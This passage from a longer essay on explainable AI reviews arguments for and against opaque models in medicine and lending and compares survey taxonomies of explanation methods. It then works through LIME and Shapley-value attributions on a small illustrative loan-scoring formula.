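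London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing should count for more than explanation. Suppose an opaque screening tool finds 92 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, with equally many false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable tool leaves seven more of every 100 people with cancer undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The charge applies only where the readable tool is less accurate, and Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

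London would restrict each model to the exact task for which it has been validated. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network accurately predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed care. He is right, but someone has to notice the difference, and a high accuracy score does not reveal it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model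 generalises, or from combining its judgement well with a clinician's.

The medical argument is also harder to apply to lending. A patient who takes lithium knows what the doctor is trying to achieve, shares that aim and can decline the drug. A more accurate lending model mainly saves the bank money. The refused applicant wants to know the bank's rule, which is different from a drug's mechanism.

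### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the appeal to accuracy with a theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they cannot explain the process. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight because it is usually right, though they cannot explain how it works. Computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed with Formanek for computer simulations, extends the idea to algorithms. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor has good grounds for believing its result.

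Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation could replace this kind of support. Suppose a hospital runs a second program that draws a diagram of how the first one works. Unless the staff have some reason to think the diagram is accurate, they have only moved their trust from one opaque process to another.

Reliability here means more than a high test score. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of it, which a bank could apply to its lending model:

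- **Verification and validation:** Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions and its outputs with real data. The bank would check that the program does its sums correctly, and that about 80 in every 100 borrowers who score 0.80 repay.
- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. The bank might retrain the model on a different sample of borrowers and see whether the scores change.
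- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use:** The bank would look at how similar models, and similar ways of building them, have worked elsewhere.
- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists judge whether the model and its results make sense. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores photographs of faces for criminality. It might do well on a technical test, but it would fail here because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

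They then add transparency as an indicator and call it necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Even when a model passes all these checks, we can be more confident in its decisions over the long run than in any single decision. The bank's five-term formula and an equally accurate model based on paying rent on time might both pass, yet the bank would refuse the applicant using one and approve her using the other. She cannot tell from the models' reliability which score the bank should have used.

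Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable result does not settle what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, doctors who believe it may still act differently. Some will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues likewise separate epistemic justification, which concerns what to believe, from moral justification.

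### Outputs that people can check

When people can check an output directly, the model's reliability hardly matters. If an AI system writes a long mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, nobody has to understand how the system found the proof. Mathematicians need to know only that the statement proved is the theorem they wanted and that the checking program applies the rules of logic correctly.

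A credit refusal cannot be checked this way. The applicant who scored 0.50 never receives the loan, so the bank never learns whether she would have repaid it. Even if she repays a loan from another lender, that does not prove the score wrong, since it gave her an even chance of repaying. There are also no agreed rules for judging whether a refusal is good, as there are for judging whether a proof is valid.

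The missing outcomes also weaken the case for reliability. A bank can validate its model only on people it lent to, which is why the auditor in the earlier example needed other lenders' records to find the 160 people the bank had wrongly refused. But in a medical trial, researchers can follow both the patients who got the treatment and those who did not.

### Krishnan's three answers

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, which they can often reach without it. She considered three of these goals separately.

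One aim of explaining a model is to justify its outputs, since whoever acts on an output needs grounds for believing it. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, argues that a reliable process provides those grounds. She adds that an account of what caused the output may not provide them. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper, *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

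Another aim is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that auditors can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can correct it without being able to interpret the model. This works for the groups that auditors think to compare. But an auditor who compared only women with men would have missed that the bank wrongly refused many people who had recently moved house. Someone who could read the model might have seen that it counted house moves.

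The remaining aim is to reconcile a person's judgement with a model's when they disagree. Krishnan suggests that the person needs to know only which features the model considered. This is enough if a loan officer knows that the applicant signed a job contract yesterday that is not yet in the bank's records, but not if the officer and the model considered the same debts and reached opposite conclusions.

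### The double standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Loan officers and judges rely partly on hunches and first impressions, and they often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Society still accepts an ordinary statement of reasons from them. Zerilli and colleagues would accept something similar from a machine, such as a list of the factors that counted most. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and they object to regulators who would give up accuracy to inspect a model's inner workings.

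Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, agrees that people can be wrong about their own reasons but argues that stating a reason affects what they do next. In experiments he discusses, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which seems to support Zerilli. But when shown the same pair later, participants kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. The resulting change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

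Peters concludes that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give, partly because others criticise them for inconsistency. A judge who gave age as her reason for a decision would feel some pressure to decide by age in future. A program that explains a black box does not influence the model in this way. If a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program reports that it relies on age, the report will stay false until a programmer notices.

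The difference is real, but it mostly benefits later defendants. The first defendant still got a false reason, and the experiments show how easily that can happen. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and he knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Institutions can also make their later decisions match the reasons they give. A bank that tells applicants debt was decisive could retrain its model until that was true.

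Peters reports a reply by the philosopher Maclure, who first points to a difference in institutions. Judicial norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual judges, but algorithms work without such norms and checks. A bank could build similar checks around a model, but the people checking it would need to know enough about its decisions to find fault with them.

### A list of acceptable reasons

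Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks refusing a loan calls for an explanation but flagging a mole for a biopsy does not, because dermatologists find it hard to say what malignant moles look like and the flag leads only to a further test. This use is riskier than it seems, because no biopsy follows when the software misses a malignant mole.

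For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins describes a catch-22:

1. An explanation gives a bank's staff control over a refusal only if they can use it to accept or overrule the refusal.
2. To do this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan.
3. If they know these considerations, they can write them into an ordinary program.
4. The bank therefore has no need for machine learning.

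The explanation here is for the staff. Robbins points out that an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her will not know whether it was high enough to justify the refusal. He concludes that if banks automate such decisions, they should use only rules that people have written.

The argument has a gap, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without being able to write the program. A bank's staff may know that jobs, debts and credit history are acceptable but not how much each should count. In the five-term formula, training supplied those weights. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A loan officer who discovered that a model counted whether applicants' phones were charged could object at once, even if she had never thought about phones.

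Robbins accepts that an explanation might reveal a useful consideration that nobody had thought of, which people could then test and add to a hand-written program. But a bank that learns its weights from data, inspects them and writes them into a fixed, readable formula has still used machine learning. So the catch-22 is a better argument against letting an opaque model refuse loans than against machine learning in general.

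### People and model together

Buijsman tries to answer the defenders of opaque models on their own terms. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and reasons as follows:

1. The outcomes that matter are the final decisions, which in high-stakes settings usually come from people and a model working together.
2. People who cannot judge whether an output is right tend to rely on the model too much or too little, so a more accurate model may not lead to better decisions.
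3. Some mistakes will get through, and people can correct them and prevent new ones more easily if they know why they happened.
4. Explanations are likely to help with both problems, so anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want them.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the way people rely on a model. Suppose that, out of 100 loan applications, the model would judge 90 correctly and a loan officer working alone would judge 80 correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2. They will disagree in the remaining 26, with the model right in 18 and the officer right in 8.

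If the officer always defers to the model, the final decisions are right in 90 cases and she contributes nothing. If she never defers, they are right in 80. If she defers in a random half of the disagreements, they are right in 85. She can improve on the model only if she can tell when to overrule it. If she could always tell, 98 decisions would be right, and if she chose wrongly in every disagreement, only 72 would be. An explanation would be worth having if it helped her decide when to overrule the model in the 26 cases where they disagree.

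The evidence that people rely on models badly is fairly strong. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, a tool with 86 per cent accuracy did not help people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, because they mostly kept to their own answers. The evidence that explanations would help is weaker. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation bring little or no improvement, and infers that they do not yet give people real understanding. He may be right, but this leaves his claim resting on a few studies of specially designed explanations and on the observation that people explain themselves to one another when the stakes are high. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, more optimistically, that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better final decisions, there is no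 objection to it based on outcomes.

His point about correcting mistakes depends less on these experiments. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the motorway. Anyone could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but the cause of the bank's mistakes about people who had recently moved can't be guessed that way. Applicants who can see their data can correct a wrong figure in it, but to dispute the reasoning they first have to know what it was.

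### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers fear that opaque systems create responsibility gaps, harms for which nobody is responsible. Suppose a doctor follows an opaque system's wrong diagnosis. They argue that she cannot answer for a conclusion she cannot explain. The developers did not choose the rule the system learned, and it makes no sense to blame the software.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors do not fully understand MRI scanners either, but they understand and control them well enough to be responsible for using them. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers can explain how a scanner produces its image and nobody can give a similar account of an opaque diagnosis, but it shows that people can be responsible for using a machine they do not fully understand. Königs, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, have also questioned whether responsibility is absent in such cases. A bank that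 chose to let a model decide could owe compensation to the 160 people it wrongly refused, even if none of its staff could say what went wrong.

Buijsman thinks opacity is a problem whether or not there is a gap, because accountability includes giving reasons and preventing the same mistake from happening again. A bank that paid the 160 people without finding the cause would probably refuse similar people the next year.

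### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman would still let institutions use opaque models, as long as people can explain the final decision. He thinks current methods cannot explain these models properly, so a strict requirement to explain them would keep them out of all high-stakes work. People can still explain the decision if it is sufficiently different from the model's output. He describes a tool for suspected sepsis that proposes hypotheses and suggests which tests to run. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, and they can explain that diagnosis without mentioning the tool.

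His example of a health insurer is closest to the loan case. An AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those with high scores. Employees judge the rest without the system's help, so every rejection comes from a person who can explain it.

Suppose the bank adopts this arrangement with an opaque model. The model approves loans by itself but can no longer refuse any. The 560 applicants it would have refused go to loan officers, who do not see their scores. Of these applicants, 160 would repay and 400 would default. If the officers lend to 100 of the 160 and mistakenly to 40 of the 400, they refuse the other 420, 60 of them mistakenly. The chance that a refusal is wrong has fallen from two in seven to one in seven, and each refused applicant can ask an officer for reasons and dispute them. However, the bank has to pay the officers and cover the losses on 40 more bad loans.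 With less capable officers, this could easily be a bad trade.

The model may still influence the refusals. Officers will know that the model approved none of the people they see, and may learn from experience that most of them are bad risks. They might then refuse too readily.

An officer's reasons can explain why the bank refused an applicant, but not why she had to satisfy an officer when the model approved her neighbour automatically. If the two have similar jobs and debts, this may be what she most wants to know. The bank could answer her only by explaining the model.

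## How surveys classify explanation methods

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) found more than 100 explanation methods in 30 surveys published since 2022. About 82 per cent of the methods appeared in fewer than five of the surveys. Surveys mostly classify methods by the same few criteria, although they often apply them differently. Nearly all consider whether people can understand the model itself, whether an explanation covers one output or the whole model, and whether the method needs access to the model's internal workings. Some also classify methods by the form of the explanation and its intended audience.

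### Five questions about a method

Nearly every survey separates interpretable models, such as the bank's five-term formula, from post hoc explanations of black boxes. Some authors call the use of interpretable models "ante-hoc" explainability.

A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Even a decision tree, a readable kind of model that sorts cases through a series of questions, can be easy to explain locally but hard to explain globally. If a lender's tree has twenty yes/no questions in a row, it can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in. But each applicant answers only twenty questions, so a loan officer could trace any single refusal in a minute or two.

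Model-agnostic methods work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. Model-specific methods use the internal workings of one kind of model, such as the connections in a neural network. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes model-specific methods as generally more precise. An outside auditor may be limited to model-agnostic methods, since a bank might let her submit test applications but keep the model's weights secret.

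Explanations also come in different forms. The bank could give the applicant with high debt, whose score of 0.50 was too low for a loan, a number for each feature, showing that low debt would have added 0.20. It could state the rule that it refuses everyone with high debt, or show her a similar past borrower who defaulted. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that she would have got the loan with low debt. If a neural network had made the decision from raw bank statements, the bank might instead report how much a broader concept such as "irregular income" had mattered.

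The same explanation can be clear to one person and useless to another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) therefore makes the audience part of its definition of explainability. It notes that even logistic regression, a simple, long-established way of predicting yes/no outcomes, may need extra explanation for non-experts. In one study it cites, people estimated outcomes correctly 10 per cent of the time when given probabilities, and 46 per cent of the time when given the same information as frequencies, such as "10 in every 100". *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that only a few papers took users' expertise into account and that none tested how long people needed to understand an explanation.

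### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Calling a model readable can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three:

- **Simulatability:** A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as with the five-term formula.
- **Decomposability:** Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the five-term formula, for instance, 0.10 is what a long credit history adds to the score.
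- **Algorithmic transparency:** People understand how the learning algorithm behaves. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best set of weights. Lipton notes that nobody can give such a guarantee for modern deep learning.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a data broker sells the bank three anonymous scores per applicant, X1, X2 and X3, and the bank adds them up. Anyone could do the sum, so the model is simulatable, but nobody at the bank could say what X1 measures, so it is not decomposable. Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network, for example, may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

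He also warns against trusting weights that look intuitive. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, a model that leaves out those features can make the vaccine look harmful, even though each weight is easy to read.

Later authors changed these definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The data broker's scores are a counterexample if the terms keep Lipton's meanings. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply algorithmic transparency to the procedure a trained model uses to produce its output. Their example is a model that gives each new case the label of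 the most similar past case. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) stays closer to Lipton and applies the term to training. So if a bank advertises an "algorithmically transparent" model, an applicant cannot tell whether she will be able to follow how it reached a decision about her or whether the bank's engineers merely understand how training works.

Surveys also disagree about which models are readable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that support vector machines, which separate cases by drawing a boundary between them, need post hoc explanation, but *Explainable AI* (2021) lists them as transparent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) counts random forests as inherently interpretable, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class all such combinations of trees as black boxes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have the better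 case, since a random forest may combine the votes of hundreds of trees, and a reader learns little about the result from any one of them.

Tests on people could settle some of these disputes, but there is no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula would behave as one variable changed.

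### How the main surveys differ

Guidotti and colleagues classify methods first by the problem a researcher wants to solve. The researcher may want to explain a whole black box by building a readable model that imitates it, explain a single outcome, inspect some aspect of the black box's behaviour (usually with a chart), or design a transparent model from the start. Within each problem, they sort methods by the type of explanation, black box and data. This works well for looking up methods when the reader already knows the problem. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later reorganised the scheme around types of data.

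*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) sorts explanation methods by model complexity, by local or global scope, and by whether the method depends on a particular kind of model.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 publications. They first separate transparent models from post hoc methods, then divide the post hoc methods into text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplifications and scores for the relevance of features. These categories can overlap because they are based on different criteria. "Local" describes what an explanation covers, "visual" how it looks, and "simplification" how it was made, so a chart of a simplified model of one decision would fit all three.

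*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than fifty surveys of explanation methods. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven recent papers and identifies four ways of building a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, and others by what they produce. A third group uses separate dimensions such as scope and access, and a fourth combines all three approaches.

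Surveys classify the same methods in conflicting ways. They label LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one output, as a surrogate model (a simple stand-in for a complicated one), a simplification or a measure of feature importance. The first two labels mean the same thing, which a newcomer is unlikely to guess. Counterfactual explanations count as local explanations in one taxonomy and as examples in another. Of two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, one taxonomy classifies only DeepLIFT as working by perturbing inputs, and another classifies only integrated gradients that way.

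Speith proposes keeping the dimensions separate and allowing a method to belong to several categories within one dimension. This removes the overlap in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' list but does not end the disagreements over classification. Speith puts counterfactuals under feature relevance, which neither of the conflicting taxonomies had done.

Recent work keeps the main distinctions. Ramachandram and colleagues classify methods as readable or post hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific, as does *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). Sovrano and colleagues make a larger change by starting from what an explanation has to achieve, in their case under EU law. They score ten well-known methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as how accurately an explanation reflects the model and how stable it is when the input changes slightly. The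 scores are expert opinions, which the researchers reached by revising all of ChatGPT's initial estimates, and are meaningful only for comparing the ten methods with one another.

### Placing one method

Suppose a bank uses a neural network with twenty inputs to decide who gets a loan. An auditor runs 10,000 past applications through it and records which ones it approves. She then trains a small decision tree to predict those decisions, not whether people repaid, so the tree learns to imitate the network. The finished tree fits on a postcard and uses the applicant's debt, job and credit history.

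The tree is easy to read, but it is a post hoc explanation because the bank still uses the network to make lending decisions. If the bank replaced the network with the tree, the tree would be an interpretable model. The explanation is global because it covers all applicants, although a single path through the tree also gives a local explanation. The method is model-agnostic because the auditor needed only the network's outputs, and the explanation takes the form of rules. Guidotti and colleagues would call this black box model explanation, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call it explanation by simplification. The likely audience is a regulator, journalist or advocate who wants to know the bank's general policy, so the moral demand it could best serve is public justification.

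How well the tree serves that demand depends on its fidelity, which none of these labels covers. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as how well the readable model imitates the black box, measured for instance by the share of cases in which the two agree. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have recently moved house, and the tree agrees with the network on 500 of them and on 8,900 of the other 9,000. Its overall fidelity is 94 per cent. It gives the public a fair picture of the bank's usual policy, but it is no use to someone who has just moved and wants to contest a refusal.

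A bigger tree could include a question about house moves, but it would be harder to read. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports that global rule-based imitations are often either inaccurate or too complex.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

High fidelity in this sense does not show that the tree reaches its outputs in the same way as the network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person who receives it, whether or not it is true of the model.

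Suppose the bank keeps its five-term formula secret, and an auditor has records of applicants' rent payments but not of their debts. For nine applicants in ten, punctual rent goes with low debt and late rent with high debt. If the auditor builds an imitation that uses rent where the bank uses debt, it will match the bank's decisions at least 90 per cent of the time. An applicant with a steady job, high debt and late rent would get from it the plausible explanation that the bank turned her down for paying her rent late. If she then starts paying on time, the bank will refuse her again because her debt is still high.

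Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another learns to imitate human players' explanations. These explanations may sound right without describing why the system acted as it did. He compares this with admissions officers who attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguise racial or gender discrimination.

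A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a lending model uses whether an applicant's phone is charged, an accurate explanation will sound absurd, but the loan officer still needs it. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust in explanations depended on faithfulness, while experts' trust depended on how well the explanations fitted what they already knew. Such an expert might reject the true explanation about phones and accept a false one about rent.

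Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness further, requiring that an explanation include only factors that influenced the output, omit only irrelevant ones, and cover the model's full rationale. A letter that told the applicant with the 0.50 score only about her debt would be true but would omit her lack of a steady job, which also lowered her score. Speith suggests adding fidelity to the taxonomies as a separate dimension. He expects model-specific methods to have higher fidelity because they use the model's internals, though their fidelity also varies.

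### Who needs to know what

The moral arguments begin with what people need explanations for. Vaassen's student needs to plan, and the 160 borrowers whom the bank wrongly refused need to contest its decisions. Lazar's political community needs to judge whether those in power are using that power properly, and a doctor or loan officer needs to check an output before acting on it. The last column of the table below matches ten methods to these needs, assuming that each explanation is faithful.

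| Method | Readable or post hoc | Covers | Needs the model's inside | What it gives | Demand it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short scoring formula | Readable | Both | Yes | Weights anyone can add up | Planning and contesting, by applicants |
| Surrogate tree | Post hoc | Whole model | No | Rules that imitate the model | Public justification |
| LIME | Post hoc | One output | No | A number per feature | Checking by experts |
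| SHAP | Post hoc | One output, or many combined | Usually no | A number per feature | Checking by experts |
| Partial dependence plot | Post hoc | Whole model | No | The average output as one feature changes | Checking by experts |
| Anchors | Post hoc | One output | No | A short rule that nearly always gives the same output | Contesting, by applicants |
| Counterfactuals | Post hoc | One output | Usually no | Changes that would alter the decision | Planning, by applicants |
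| Similar cases, as a network represents them | Post hoc | One output | Yes | Past examples | Checking by experts; contesting unequal treatment |
| Integrated gradients | Post hoc | One output | Yes | A number per input | Checking by experts |
| TCAV | Post hoc | Whole model | Yes | The importance of a chosen concept | Checking by experts; public justification |

LIME and counterfactuals are both post hoc, local and usually model-agnostic, but LIME gives an applicant a list of numbers that does not tell her what to change. A counterfactual could help her plan, and so could a short scoring formula, although the two differ in both stage and scope. The technical labels are still useful to engineers, who need to know whether a method will run on their model.

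Researchers have studied some goals of explanation more than others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues matched papers to nine goals. They listed more than 100 papers under informativeness, which mostly means learning how a model works, but 14 under fairness and one under privacy. Contesting a decision was not among the nine, and Lipton had complained in 2016 that little published work addressed it. He thought an explanation could support a challenge only if it made claims that people could disprove, and if there was a way to change the decision once they had.

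Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, attribute part of the problem to machine-learning researchers using the word "explanation" differently from its use in law and philosophy. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, illustrates what the narrower machine-learning sense leaves out with the example of Nora, a competent job applicant rejected by an algorithm. Most methods would show her which of her features affected the prediction or roughly how the model reached it. She might also ask who was in the training data, or why the company represented her by those features. Kasirzadeh argues that matching methods to roles such as developer, operator and decision subject is not enough, because policy-makers and ethicists also have to judge the system, and their questions involve values as well as facts.

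*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) found that the surveys' criteria do not by themselves help a practitioner pick a method, and built a taxonomy out of questions a developer might ask. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) argues more generally that the choice of method should depend on what needs explaining, to whom and why. If an applicant wants to contest a bank's refusal because she suspects it had the wrong figure for her debts, a copy of her data might help her more than any method in the table.

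## Explanations that score each input

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients explain an output by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution. A bank could use one to tell a refused applicant how much her debt and her job each counted against her. But the numbers depend on choices that she normally never sees.

The bank's five-term formula is small enough to show those choices at work:

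score = 0.40 + 0.10J + 0.20D + 0.10H + 0.10JD

The applicant has no steady job (J=0), high debt (D=0) and a long credit history (H=1). She scores 0.50 and needs 0.65.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around a single case, as a curve looks almost straight close up. The method has five steps:

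1. The computer makes many variations of the case by changing some of its features at random. In a text it deletes words, and in a photograph it greys out patches.
2. It runs every variation through the model and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original case. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
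4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results by making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The user usually caps the number of features in the formula.
5. It reports the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

Only eight kinds of applicant are possible under the loan formula, so the computer can use them all instead of a random sample. If σ is so large that all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

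0.375 + 0.15J + 0.25D + 0.10H

Low debt gets 0.25. It adds 0.20 to the score of someone without a steady job and 0.30 to the score of someone with one, and 0.25 is the average. If the computer fits the formula only to the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one answer, it gets

0.40 + 0.10J + 0.20D + 0.10H

Now low debt gets 0.20, the amount it would add for someone without a steady job. Intermediate settings give figures in between. For example, low debt gets 0.22 if each changed answer cuts a variation's weight to a quarter.

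The narrow fit suits this applicant better, because 0.20 is exactly what she would gain by reducing her debt alone. The wide fit also gets her current score wrong, giving 0.475 instead of 0.50. A neighbourhood can be too narrow, however, because a decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a dividing line. A very narrow neighbourhood around most cases would therefore give every feature a score of zero.

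Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that perhaps no linear formula will fit a model that is strongly non-linear even near the input being explained, and suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten features for any one text, so that they knew which features mattered. They report that LIME found more than 90 per cent of those features.

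With many features, the random sampling can also make two runs on the same case give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to several such sources of uncertainty. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine-learning models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. The input features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and a reference output.

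Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has a steady job, low debt and a long credit history, and who scores 0.90. The computer starts from this reference applicant and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. If it switches the job first and then the debt, each change lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.90 to 0.70 and then to 0.50. If it switches the debt first, the score falls by 0.30 to 0.60, and switching the job then lowers it by only 0.10.

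The order matters because the formula gives a bonus for having a steady job and low debt together, and whichever feature changes first loses the whole bonus. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is −0.15 for the job and −0.25 for the debt. Credit history gets 0, because both people have a long one. In general, the value for feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

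M is the number of features, S is a set of features that the computer has already switched, and v(S) is the model's output after those switches. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions:

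- **Local accuracy:** The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Here −0.15 and −0.25 make −0.40, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.50.
- **Missingness:** A feature that is missing from the case gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem determines how to divide the difference between two outputs, but someone must first choose the output to compare with.

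### The choice of reference

If the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who has no steady job, high debt and a short credit history, the reference score is 0.40. The two people differ only in credit history, so credit history gets +0.10 and every other input gets 0. The table shows two more references.

| Reference | Its score | Job | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
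| Steady job, low debt, long history | 0.90 | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.40 |
| No steady job, low debt, long history | 0.70 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Average of all eight kinds of applicant | 0.625 | −0.0625 | −0.1125 | +0.05 | −0.125 |
| No steady job, high debt, short history | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Every row correctly explains her score under the same formula. The top row explains why she scored lower than someone with every advantage, and the bottom row explains why she scored higher than someone with none.

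Someone who asks why the bank refused her usually wants to know what separates her from people it approved. The bottom row doesn't show this, because the bank would refuse that reference applicant too. An average over all applicants is a common reference in practice, but it is not much better here, since 0.625 is also below the threshold. The top two rows compare her with people who got loans, but her job counts against her in only one of them. She therefore needs to know which reference was used as well as the numbers.

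Even with a suitable reference, the numbers are easy to misread. A steady job would raise her score only to 0.60, and the bank would refuse her again, but she will expect 0.65 and a loan if she takes −0.15 to mean that the job would add 0.15. The −0.15 includes half of the bonus for having a job and low debt together, and she cannot get any of that bonus while her debt is high. Similarly, the 0 for credit history does not mean that her history is irrelevant, because without it she would score 0.40.

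A similar choice arises when features are related. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how to define an absent feature is often the most consequential decision in a Shapley calculation. The computer can replace an absent feature's value with values from other applicants, regardless of this applicant's other features, or it can use only values that are likely given those features. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

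Suppose half of all applicants have low debt, half pay their rent on time, and the two agree for nine applicants in ten. For an applicant with high debt and late rent, the 0.20D term alone is 0, compared with an average of 0.10. If the calculation ignores the link between debt and rent, debt gets −0.10 and rent gets 0. If it takes the link into account, debt gets −0.06 and rent gets −0.04, because late rent is a sign of high debt. Rent then gets a score even though the formula does not include it. Ignoring the link avoids this, but relies on the model's outputs for combinations of features that may hardly ever occur.

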